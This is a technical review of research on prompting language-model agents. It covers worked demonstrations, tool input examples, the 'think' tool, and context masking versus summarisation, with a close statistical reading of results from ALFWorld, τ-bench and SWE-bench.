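
### The missing commands

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct agents succeed because the examples resemble the new task. In their view, the model retrieves and adapts a similar run instead of reasoning. They point out that up to 80 percent of the actions are the same across task types, so a model that could reason should be able to use an example from a different type.

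The remaining actions, however, are often the ones that define the task. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, a peer-reviewed version of the study, list which examples each task type received:

| New task | Examples shown | Command missing from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean an object | Cool | Cleaning |
| Heat an object | Put | Heating |
| Cool an object | Put two | Cooling |
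| Examine under a lamp | Clean | Switching on the lamp |
| Put an object somewhere | Examine | Probably putting an object down |
| Put two objects somewhere | Heat | None |

The last column follows from what each task requires. An agent that has to heat a potato, for example, never sees the heating command. It may work out that it needs the microwave but not know how to word the command, and the game responds to an invalid command only with "Nothing happens." Even a model that reasoned well would have to guess, so the near-zero success with two mismatched examples is partly a result of missing instructions. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving the model a list of commands along with the mismatched runs.

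Two smaller experiments come closer to doing this. In the first, GPT-3.5-Instruct received example runs in which the agent puts away one object, and then had to put away two. The commands are the same and the agent only needs to repeat the procedure, but success fell from 52 percent to 9. Some of the drop could be because putting away two objects is harder. In the ReAct experiments, PaLM averaged 65 percent on one-object tasks and 24 percent on two-object tasks, even with matching examples.

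In the second experiment, the examples showed the agent heating an object and putting it somewhere, while the new task was only to put an object somewhere. Success fell from 18 percent to zero, even though the examples contained every command the agent needed. ALFWorld averages about 22 test games per task type, so 18 percent is only about four games. Together, the two experiments suggest that missing commands don't fully explain the failures, at least for this model.

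### What kind of similarity matters

The examples don't have to resemble the new task in their details. In another variation, the Arizona State group changed the destination in each example so that it never matched the new task, and added pointless repeated actions. No model's score changed by more than chance could explain. WebShop results also suggest this. The prompt contains a single example run, the purchase of a citrus deodorant, and PaLM used it to complete 40 percent of 500 shopping requests for all sorts of products. Those requests shared the same sequence of steps: search, pick a product, choose the options and buy.

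GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 27.6 percent to 1.6 percent in the synonym test, which was meant to change only names. An error in the test makes this apparent counterexample hard to interpret. In the printed example, the automatic replacement also changed letters inside other words, turning "open" into "oballpointpen" and "potato" into "saucepanato". The example therefore taught the model a command for opening the fridge that the game would not accept. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus scored about as well as before, despite the faulty text.

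The evidence better supports the conclusion that a demonstration helps when its commands and sequence of steps carry over to the new task. Agents that depend on examples this way may also be reasoning, since people too find a problem easier to solve after seeing a similar one worked out. For the flight agent, an example run that moves a booking from Friday to Saturday should help with any other change of date. It would help less with a refund, which needs a different tool and perhaps different checks.

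### Thoughts helped some models and hindered others

Verma and colleagues also conclude that the content of the thoughts has little influence on success. Their results support this for the GPT models, whose scores changed no more with placebo thoughts than chance could explain. Claude Opus, however, completed 34 of 60 games with normal thoughts in the examples and 18 with placebo thoughts, a larger drop than chance would usually produce.

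The 2025 version adds a test with the same examples but no thoughts. A later version of GPT-4 completed 70 percent of the games this way and 26.7 percent with thoughts. Claude Opus completed 43.3 percent without thoughts and 56.6 percent with them, though a difference of that size could be chance. GPT-4's result is the opposite of PaLM's in 2022, when PaLM did better with thoughts. With examples of actions alone, GPT-4 did about as well as PaLM had with the best ReAct prompt, and adding thoughts removed most of the benefit of the examples.

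The position of the thoughts mattered too. The group moved all the thoughts in each run into one long thought at the start, so the example showed the agent making a complete plan before it acted. The success rate rose from 27.6 percent to 46.6 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 44.7 to 61.9 for GPT-3.5-Instruct and from 23.3 to 43.3 for GPT-4. It fell slightly for Claude Opus, from 56.6 to 50. Planning ahead suits ALFWorld because nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it. The plan can also leave exact places open and have the agent check likely locations one by one.

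The poor results with step-by-step thoughts may have come partly from the models failing to act on them properly. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct chose an invalid next action 40 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so about 80 percent of the time.

### How far the Arizona State results can be trusted

Some scores in the study depend more on formatting than on planning. GPT-4o completed no games under any prompt because it added explanations to its actions, which the harness could not parse. Bhambri and colleagues kept the parser strict so that all the models would face the same conditions. The Claude models also failed every game until the group instructed them to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1 percent. Comparing one model's scores under different examples is therefore safer than comparing scores between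 models.

The 2025 version extends the tests to WebShop, but success there was at most 9 percent with any prompt, compared with 40 percent in the original ReAct experiment. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that choosing shopping requests at random may have made them less similar to the example. This seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the example, a deodorant purchase, could hardly have resembled most of the original 500 requests either. With scores this low, the WebShop tests can't distinguish good prompts from bad ones. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 50 requests each, so a difference of four percentage points is two purchases.

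GPT-3.5-Instruct's score with matching examples is 44.7 percent in the first version and 50.7 percent in the second, while its scores for the other prompts are the same in both. The second version also adds 95 percent confidence intervals, but their width corresponds to 100 games per score, so they are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude Opus, which played only 60.

None of this undermines the main result, which the group found again with the later version of GPT-4, whose success rate fell from 26.7 percent to 3.3 percent with two mismatched examples. But the group used the same prompts in the same environment, so this is not an independent replication. All of the models are also several generations old.

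### From example runs to trained tool use

In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues also trained two smaller PaLM models on 3,000 runs in which ReAct had answered a HotpotQA question correctly. This was an early version of the approach that has since made example runs less necessary. Of the four methods tested on these models, ReAct was the worst before training and the best afterwards. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

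The researchers saw a practical reason to prefer training. Complex tasks with many possible actions need more demonstrations, which could easily exceed the prompt length that models accepted in 2022. Context windows are now far larger, but a demonstration still takes up space at every step.

Developers now train models to call tools, and harnesses such as Codex send a definition of each tool with the prompt. In *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a list of executable actions as the conventional way to set up an agent, but argue that such lists become impractical when the number of possible actions grows very large. An ALFWorld agent with such a list would know the heating command even if its examples showed only cleaning. Current agents should therefore depend less on closely matched examples than the 2024 models did. Some developers now put short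 example calls in the tool definitions to show the format of a call without a complete run.

### Worked examples and reasoning models

Demonstrations may hurt the performance of reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of its R1 model, and advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. The report gives no figures with this advice. It also notes that R1 could not yet use tools, so the statement concerns questions and answers rather than agents.

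Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested the claim under conditions that should have favored examples. They evaluated five models, three from the Qwen3 series and two trained on R1's output, on questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, along with high-quality solutions.

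Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. On AIME, one example reduced it by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three examples by as much as 35 percent. On GPQA, it fell by 1 to 5 percent with one example and 4 to 8 percent with three. The two models trained on R1's output also did worse, even though the example solutions were in the style of their training data.

The researchers found that models often treated the new problem as if it were the example. In one AIME problem, the task is to find ways to choose chairs without choosing three in a row. The example had a stricter rule, which didn't allow even two in a row. The model could have used the example's method of listing neighboring chairs, but it skipped that step and applied the stricter rule.

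In a second case, the example and the new problem both use the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied the step of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues call this a misapplied shortcut, but the step is correct if each digit appears exactly once, because a number made from those digits is divisible by 11 only when the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. The model may still have gone wrong by ignoring another condition, that the last digit must be even.

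These results differ from those in ALFWorld, where similar examples were the ones that helped, but in both settings the models appear to have followed the example closely. Copying the steps works in ALFWorld because two cleaning tasks have the same solution apart from the object and its location. It can fail on competition problems, which may look alike and need different arguments. An agent could make the same mistake when requests sound similar but require different actions. For example, customers use almost the same words to request a flight change as to ask what it would cost, but only the first request calls for a booking.

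### Reasoning models sometimes gain from examples

DeepSeek's warning does not hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77 percent with no examples to 91.29 percent with 30. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), examples improved Gemini 2.0's results on algebra tasks both with and without its reasoning module. The benefit leveled off at about ten examples, and results mostly declined beyond 50.

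More recent results are also mixed. *Absurd World* (2026) gives models problems set in a world with altered rules. An updated version of R1 answered all of one set correctly without examples and between 88 and 98 percent with them, depending on the rules. Most other models also lost accuracy, some far more, though Qwen-2.5-72B remained almost perfect. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), however, examples raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news texts and 3.4 points on legal texts. Only one of ten models got worse on the news texts, and two got worse on the legal texts.

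A possible explanation is that examples help when they contain information the model lacks. A model can't work out by reasoning exactly where a dataset's labels separate a good review from a very good one, but it can get a fair idea from 30 labeled reviews. The commands in ALFWorld are a similar case. But a strong model already knows how to approach a math problem, so an example adds little and may mislead it.

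*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) supports part of this explanation. Its experiments corrected the format of every answer before scoring, so examples could help only by improving the reasoning. Under this scoring, Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3.2-3B did best with no examples, while weaker or older models still benefited from them. For capable models, the examples had mainly shown the output format.

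These experiments used single questions, not long tasks with tools, so they did not test whether a demonstration helps an agent order its steps or decide when to stop. The results are a reason to test an agent with and without them, but they don't show that agents built on reasoning models should have no demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues also found a way to keep some of the benefit of examples while reducing the copying. The model compares the example problem with the new one, notes how they differ, and then writes down which methods from the example's solution carry over. It solves the new problem with those notes in the prompt but without the example. With this procedure, GPT-4.1's score on AIME rose from 34 to 48 percent. A simpler version, which removes the example only before the final answer, recovered part of the loss but still did worse than using no example.

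A harness could apply the same idea by showing the agent a demonstration while it writes its plan, then removing the demonstration before the first tool call. The agent would then have the order of steps in its own words, and the prompt would not contain another customer's booking number and dates that the agent could copy by mistake.

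## Example tool calls and worked reasoning in Claude's prompts

Current agents rarely need a demonstration to learn what a tool call looks like, but a worked example can still supply something that the tool's definition leaves out, such as a company's date format or a way to check a request against its rules. Anthropic has published a test of each use. Agents did better with examples in both tests, but neither shows how much of the gain came from the examples themselves. Researchers at Patronus AI and Columbia University later ran a test that changed only the example.

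### What a schema leaves open

A tool definition for Claude has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The schema gives each input's type, such as text or a whole number, and can restrict an input to a fixed set of values or mark it as required. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a new optional field, `input_examples`, where developers can put sample inputs.

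The post illustrates the field with a tool for creating support tickets, whose schema requires only a title. The three examples are an urgent login failure, a request for dark mode and a documentation task.

| Input | What the schema specifies | What the examples add |
|---|---|---|
| Due date | Text | Year, month and day, as in 2024-11-06 |
| Reporter's ID | Text | "USR-" and five digits |
| Labels | A list of text items | Lowercase, with a hyphen between words |
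| Reporter's contact details | Optional email and phone | Present for the login failure, absent for dark mode |
| Escalation | Optional level, manager alert and time limit | Present only for the critical ticket, with a four-hour limit |

Suppose a user reports that an online checkout has stopped working. Both of these invented calls satisfy the schema:

```
Without examples
create_ticket(title="Checkout is down", priority="critical",
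              reporter={id: "Priya Shah"}, due_date="tomorrow")

With examples
create_ticket(title="Checkout is down", priority="critical",
              labels=["bug", "checkout", "production"],
              reporter={id: "USR-20417", name: "Priya Shah",
                        contact: {email: "priya@example.com"}},
              due_date="2026-12-06",
              escalation={level: 2, notify_manager: true, sla_hours: 4})
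```

The ticket system might reject the first call, or accept it and lose the due date. Claude's API has a strict mode that guarantees that inputs match the schema, but it would allow both calls because "tomorrow" is text.

The three examples leave some questions open. Only one ticket is critical, so Claude can't tell whether every critical ticket has a four-hour limit or just the login failure. None of the tickets has high priority, and only one of the five labels contains a hyphen. Each example also shows only an input, without the request before it or the result after it. Unlike a ReAct run, it doesn't show where the agent should look up a user's ID or what it should do if it can't find one.

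Developers could write down many of these conventions without using examples. The description can give the date format, and a schema can include a pattern that the text must match. The ticket tool in the post has no descriptions, so the illustration compares examples with a bare schema rather than with a well-documented tool.

### From 72 to 90 percent

Anthropic's post reports that examples raised accuracy "on complex parameter handling" from 72 to 90 percent in internal testing. It doesn't name the model or say how many tasks, tools and examples the test involved. It also doesn't say whether the whole call had to be right to count as accurate, or whether the tools already had detailed descriptions.

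The missing sample size probably matters less than what the examples were compared with. Even with only 50 test calls for each version, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 15 points. But if the tools had no descriptions, a few sentences about dates and IDs might have produced much of the same gain.

The 90 percent accuracy is also an average. If each call independently has a 90 percent chance of being correct, an agent that makes five such calls will get them all right 59 percent of the time. At 72 percent, it would do so 19 percent of the time.

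### Descriptions come first

Anthropic's current documentation ranks examples below descriptions. *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, covering what the tool does, when to use it and when not to, what each input means, and any limitations. It also suggests adding examples for tools with nested, optional or format-sensitive inputs. It gives no figures to support ranking descriptions above examples.

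Some independent evidence suggests that tool descriptions matter. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) compared comprehensive and minimal descriptions for seven models. Minimal descriptions worsened one error measure for every model, roughly doubling it for most. The effect on the benchmark's other two measures varied between models.

Examples use fairly few tokens. Anthropic estimates 20 to 50 for a simple one and 100 to 200 for a complex one. The API rejects any example that doesn't match the schema, so a developer who changes an input's type will find out if an old example no longer fits. The examples are part of the tool definition, so they remain in the prompt when the harness compacts the transcript.

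Anthropic's 2025 post recommends adding examples only where a tool's schema leaves the correct usage unclear. It recommends one to five per tool, with realistic data and a mix of minimal, partial and full inputs. For prompts in general, Anthropic has recommended three to five examples. Its *Prompting best practices* adds that they should vary enough to keep Claude from picking up unintended patterns. For instance, if all the sample tickets were critical, Claude might mark every new ticket critical.

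### A tool for writing thoughts

A demonstration can also show how to reason about a request before making any tool call. Anthropic's *The "think" tool*, published in March 2025, tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the customer-service tasks in τ-bench. Like a thought in ReAct, a call to the think tool only adds text to the transcript.

On the airline tasks, Anthropic compared four setups:

- **Baseline.** Claude had neither the tool nor extended thinking.
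- **Tool alone.** Claude could call the tool but received no extra guidance.
- **Tool with prompt.** Claude also received instructions and two worked examples of reasoning.
- **Extended thinking.** Claude reasoned at length before starting its response, without the tool.

The added prompt included instructions for Claude to use the tool after receiving tool results and before acting or replying. Claude was to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the information it needed and that its plan followed the policy, and check the tool results for errors.

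In the first worked example, a customer wants to cancel a flight. The notes list what to check: how long ago the customer booked, the ticket class, the insurance, and whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip. In the second, a customer wants three tickets to New York with two checked bags each. The notes show the baggage fee calculation for each membership tier. Regular members get one free bag per passenger, so the three extra bags cost 150 dollars, while silver and gold members pay nothing. The notes then list the limits on payment methods and end with a five-step plan.

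The table gives pass^k for one to five attempts. Anthropic did not test the added prompt on the retail tasks.

| Tasks and setup | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline, baseline | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| Airline, tool alone | 0.404 | 0.254 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| Airline, extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| Airline, tool with prompt | 0.584 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.356 | 0.340 |
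| Retail, baseline | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.643 | 0.607 | 0.583 |
| Retail, tool alone | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.626 |
| Retail, extended thinking | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.548 |

The post's text gives different airline figures for k = 1, with 0.570 for the tool and prompt and 0.370 for the baseline, which reduces the gain from 25 points to 20. The post doesn't explain the discrepancy.

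### How often Claude solved each airline task

The airline scores exactly match five runs of each of the 50 tasks, so we can work out how many tasks Claude solved five times, four times and so on. With the tool and prompt, pass^5 is 0.340, so Claude solved 17 tasks in all five runs. Pass^4 is 0.356, or 17.8 out of 50. A task solved four times in five adds 1/5 to that total, because only one of the five ways to choose four runs contains no failure. The extra 0.8 therefore comes from four such tasks. The same method gives the rest of the table.

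| Successes in five runs | Baseline | Tool alone | Extended thinking | Tool with prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 0 | 20 | 13 | 16 | 6 |

With the tool alone, Claude solved seven more airline tasks at least once than in the baseline, but the number it solved in every trial did not increase. Anthropic's claim that the improvements from thinking lasted up to k = 5 is therefore true of the retail tasks and of the airline tasks with the added prompt, but not of the airline tasks with the tool alone.

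The added prompt more than tripled the number of tasks that Claude solved every time. Even so, 27 tasks had mixed results, compared with 25 in the baseline. By the Princeton group's measure of outcome consistency, the version with the prompt would score 0.55 and the baseline 0.60, because the baseline failed 20 tasks every time. A customer would still much prefer the version with the prompt.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. If two equally good setups were rerun, their scores could differ by almost 7 points on the airline tasks and a little over 3 points on the retail tasks. These margins are based on the average variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), where p is a task's success rate. That average equals pass^1 minus pass^2, because pass^1 is the average of p across tasks and pass^2 is the average of p².

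The added prompt's 18-point gain over the tool alone is far outside that margin. The tool's 7-point gain on the airline tasks is borderline. On the retail tasks, its 3-point gain and the small drop with extended thinking could both easily be chance. These calculations don't account for the known faults in the original airline tasks.

### What the worked examples contributed

Anthropic suggests that Claude did so well with the prompt because it "benefitted the most from being given examples of how to 'think.'" The experiment can't confirm this, because the prompt added instructions and examples together. The instruction to use the tool after every tool result may have made Claude use it more often. The examples also repeated airline rules about baggage and payment, so they may have helped more by reminding Claude of the policy than by showing it how to reason. A fifth setup with the instructions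 but no examples would have helped separate these effects.

The comparison with extended thinking has a similar limitation. Claude got the prompt with the tool but not with extended thinking, so the 17-point difference doesn't show that reasoning in the tool worked better. Without the prompt, the tool and extended thinking scored almost the same at k = 1.

Anthropic also doesn't say how it optimized the prompt, or whether it used the 50 test tasks to do it. Both worked examples deal with common airline requests, so the gain may be smaller for requests that don't resemble them. Choosing common requests is not a fault in itself, since a real airline could do the same when writing its own examples.

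Both examples include getting the customer's confirmation before acting, which demonstrates user control. But τ-bench doesn't check for confirmation, so its scores don't show whether the examples made Claude ask for it more often.

Anthropic tried a similar tool on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The tool's description included suggestions for using it. Anthropic compared 30 samples with the tool against 144 without, and found an average improvement of 1.6 percent. The size of the test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but again the result doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the guidance. According to the post, long or complex guidance worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's description, though it gives no figures.

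### Thinking between tool calls

Anthropic later added a note to the post recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases. In early 2025, the tool had the advantage of letting Claude stop and think after receiving new information, whereas extended thinking came before the response. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a mode in which Claude also reasons about each tool result before deciding what to do next. On most models, thinking is now on by default or can be turned on with one parameter.

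Copying the 2025 think tool into a current agent may cause problems because the tool's only input is a thought. Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse a call if an input is for its thinking or step-by-step reasoning.

The new advice covers where Claude should reason, but not whether worked examples of reasoning still help. The 2025 experiment didn't combine such examples with extended thinking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old. Anthropic advises developers to treat a technique as measured only on the model named with it, and to retest it before using it with another.

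### Changing only the example

*DETOUR* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about helping people recall a name, provides a cleaner test of demonstrations. In one task, a user is trying to remember a movie. One of its actors also appeared in a thriller about a man who lost his memory, and an attached picture shows the Universal Studios globe. The agent can search the web and question a second model, called the Memory Agent, which has a picture of an astronaut but may describe only what is visible in it. The thriller is *The Bourne Identity*, starring Matt Damon, and the answer is *The Martian*.

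The tool for questioning the Memory Agent accepts any text, so almost every call has the right form, but asking a useful question is difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked what movie the user had watched, who the actors were and what the title was, although the Memory Agent kept replying that the picture contained no such information. Claude eventually answered *Apollo 13*.

The human annotators who wrote the questions also wrote out how they would solve them. In one solution, the annotator is looking for a website-building plugin and asks whether its logo shows an animal. The Memory Agent replies that the picture shows a row of horizontal sticks. The annotator connects these with the strokes of the E in the logo of Elementor, the correct answer.

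The agent's prompt always contains one written solution as a demonstration. Li and colleagues kept the core instructions the same and tested 56 different solutions, each on 100 other questions.

| Model | Accuracy with worst example | Accuracy with best example | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 54.8% | 18.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 59.6% | 14.1 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27.0% | 68.4% | 41.4 points |

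The best and worst of 56 scores will differ even if every example is equally good. If answers varied between runs as much as those of the median agent in the Princeton study, running one example 56 times would produce a spread of about 14 points. Chance could account for much of the spread for GPT-5 and Gemini, but not for Kimi. However, GPT-5's results changed little across three runs of the full benchmark, so the examples may explain more of its spread than this estimate suggests. Repeat runs of individual examples would have settled the question, but Li and colleagues don't report any.

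They also looked for what the better examples had in common. They calculated the share of each example's words that were "memory", as a rough measure of how much the example dealt with the Memory Agent. Examples with a higher share tended to produce better results. The rank correlations were 0.21 for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT-5 and 0.25 for Kimi, but only GPT-5's was statistically significant. For GPT-5, one more "memory" per 100 words was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 0.8 points.

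This is weak support for the idea that examples should show the agent using the difficult tool, because the solutions also differed in subject, length and quality of reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an example could mention the Memory Agent often and still contain bad logic. The test shows that the choice of example can matter a great deal, at least for Kimi. But it had no version with the Memory Agent and no demonstration, so we can't tell whether a typical example is better than none.

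Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the Memory Agent an average of 8.9 times per task, compared with 4.6 in the human solutions, and it was less accurate on tasks where it asked more. Li and colleagues think the agents fixated on getting a direct answer. Harder tasks could also have led to both more queries and more mistakes.

### The right form and the right tool

Examples help most clearly with the form of a call, such as how to write a date or which optional inputs belong together. Anthropic lists choosing the wrong tool and giving incorrect inputs as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as one that notifies a user and one that notifies a channel. Its post suggests that examples can also help Claude choose between similar tools, but the 72-to-90 result covers only input handling.

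Agents with large tool libraries can use a different method, in which Claude searches for tools and loads only the relevant definitions. The post reports that this raised accuracy from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Opus 4.5. These figures are also averages, so they don't show whether the agent makes the same choice each time.

The "think" experiment repeated its tasks, but it scored the final result rather than each call. An agent that called the wrong tool, noticed and recovered could still have scored well. To find out whether examples make tool choice more reliable, developers would need to run the same requests several times with and without examples, and record which tool the agent called at each step.

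## SWE-agent: one demonstration and a short window of tool outputs

In 2024 a group at Princeton released SWE-agent, a program-repair agent whose prompt contained one complete worked example and only the five latest tool outputs in full. The group tested the agent on 300 tasks with and without each feature. Both features seemed to help, but neither difference was large enough to trust with that number of tasks.

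Researchers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, later compared masking with compaction on 500 tasks. In most settings, both methods roughly halved costs and had little effect on success. A 2026 retest found that masking can instead increase costs when cached tokens are cheap. Other groups have begun training models to work from their own summaries.

### One recorded run and five tool outputs

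In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested an agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a report of the problem, and edits the code. It succeeds only if the edited code passes all the tests for that problem.

SWE-agent gave the model special commands for searching the code, viewing a file 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. At each step the model wrote a thought and one command, as in ReAct. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 3.8 percent for the best earlier system.

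The demonstration was a recording of a successful run on a separate development task, a rounding error in a Python library. In its last three steps, the agent reran a test script, whose output had changed from 344 to the correct 345, deleted the script, and submitted the fix. The model also received a note that the run showed how to use the interface and that it didn't have to follow the run exactly. Yang and colleagues think the demonstration mainly taught the model to format its commands. They were unsure whether it helped with problem-solving, because software problems vary so much.

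The harness replaced every tool output except the last five with a line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)". This left room for more steps and removed outdated information, such as views of files the agent had since edited. When the model produced a badly formatted response and then corrected it, the harness deleted the bad one from the transcript. The remaining commands were all well formed, so they served as further examples.

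### Differences of five and nine tasks

To save money, Yang and colleagues tested variations of SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, using GPT-4 Turbo. They also tested a simpler agent that had only ordinary Linux commands.

| Version | Tasks solved | Success |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-agent with demonstration and last five outputs | 54 | 18.0% |
| Same, without demonstration | 49 | 16.3% |
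| Same, with full history | 45 | 15.0% |
| Linux commands only, with demonstration | 33 | 11.0% |
| Linux commands only, without demonstration | 22 | 7.3% |

They ran the standard version of SWE-agent six times, and its scores ranged only from 17.3 to 18.7 percent. That makes a three-point difference look convincing. But the group also reported pass@k for one to six attempts, which is enough to work out how often the agent solved each task:

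| Successes in six runs | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of tasks | 20 | 12 | 8 | 19 | 15 | 24 | 202 |

The agent solved 98 tasks at least once but only 20 in all six runs, so its pass^6 was 6.7 percent. The other 78 changed outcome between runs, which should give a single run's score a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The six scores happened to vary less than that. Two equally good versions of the agent could differ by almost four points, or 12 tasks, if each ran once.

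By this standard, the demonstration's gain of five tasks and the short window's gain of nine could both be due to chance. If the baseline is the average of all six standard runs, the margin narrows to three points, which makes the window's effect borderline. The group repeated only the standard version, so the results can't show whether either feature made the agent more consistent.

Yang and colleagues also compared the short window with the full history on 37 development tasks, using eight combinations of model and settings, with five attempts per task. The short window did better in seven of the eight combinations, though usually by only one or two points. This may be partly because each task had a budget of four dollars. A longer transcript makes every step more expensive, so an agent with the full history would run out of money sooner.

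The demonstration appears to have helped the Linux-only agent more, with a gain of 11 tasks. If that agent's results varied between runs about as much, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, so the 3.7-point gain is probably real. A larger gain for the Linux-only agent would fit the group's view that simple, well-documented commands reduce the need for demonstrations. However, the two gains differ by only six tasks, which again could be chance. The demonstration also raised the Linux-only agent's average cost per solved task from $0.79 to $1.46.

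The amount of text in each tool output had a clearer effect than how long the harness kept it. When the file viewer showed whole files instead of 100 lines, success fell from 18.0 to 12.7 percent.

### Masking and compaction on the same transcript

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of short-term memory: the full history, a masked transcript like SWE-agent's, and summaries like those in OpenHands, another coding agent. They expected masking to work well because tool outputs made up about 84 percent of the text in an average SWE-agent turn.

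Masking has one parameter, the window M. When the harness builds the prompt for turn t, it treats the output of each earlier turn i as follows:

```
i < t - M      replace the output with a placeholder
i ≥ t - M      keep the output in full
```

Compaction has two parameters, N and M. Once N + M turns have accumulated since the last summary, a language model summarizes the oldest N, together with any previous summary. The harness keeps the latest M turns in full.

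In this invented transcript, M = 2 for both methods and N = 3 for compaction. The agent has finished five turns, and the harness is building the prompt for turn 6.

| Turn | Command | Output | Masking | Compaction |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "round" | Six matches | Thought and command only | Part of the summary |
| 2 | Open `fields.py` | 100 lines of code | Thought and command only | Part of the summary |
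| 3 | Run `test.py` | 344 | Thought and command only | Part of the summary |
| 4 | Edit line 61 | 100 lines of new code | Full turn | Full turn |
| 5 | Run `test.py` | 345 | Full turn | Full turn |

The summary might be "The rounding bug is in fields.py. Before the fix, test.py printed 344." This keeps the 344, which the masked transcript no longer contains unless a later thought mentions it.

At turn 7, masking also removes the output of turn 4. Compaction changes nothing until turn 9, when it combines the old summary and turns 4 to 6 into a new summary. A masked transcript keeps growing slowly because the thoughts and commands remain, while compaction keeps the length within limits.

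### Half the cost for similar success

Lindenbauer and colleagues added compaction to SWE-agent and ran each method once on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark. They used M = 10 for both methods and N = 21 for compaction, so the first summary came after 31 turns. They had chosen these values in trials with a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 150 of the tasks.

| Model | Success: full history | Masking | Summary | Cost per task: full history | Masking | Summary |
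|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the strongest model, masking saved 68 cents per task, or 340 dollars over the benchmark. The model's success rate was 1.4 points higher with masking than with the full history, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 points lower to 4.4 points higher. In the first four rows, no success rate differs statistically significantly from that with the full history. The evidence supports masking being about as good as compaction for these models, but it doesn't show that either method makes agents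 more successful.

Qwen3-32B with thinking was a weak test of both methods because half of its runs ended within 15 turns, long before the first summary would have been made. Its success rates with the full history and with summaries still differed by 1.8 points, but most of that difference must be random variation between runs.

These results don't measure consistency, because each agent attempted each task once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the same benchmark, using three models in two harnesses, and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

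### Gemini with thinking did worse

Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking is the exception. Its success rate fell by 4.0 points with masking and by 9.0 with summaries. The drop with masking is barely statistically significant and could be chance, since the table contains ten such comparisons. The drop with summaries, equal to 45 tasks, is very unlikely to be chance.

Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that both methods cut costs "without significantly reducing downstream performance", but that isn't true of this row. They don't explain the result. The model could use at most 800 tokens for thinking, but the same limit applied when it had the full history.

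The exception matters because developers now commonly build agents on reasoning models. Of the two thinking settings in the table, only Gemini's produced runs long enough to test compaction properly, and it did worse with compaction. One model is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning models need their full history, but the results in the other four rows don't rule it out.

### Why summaries led to longer runs

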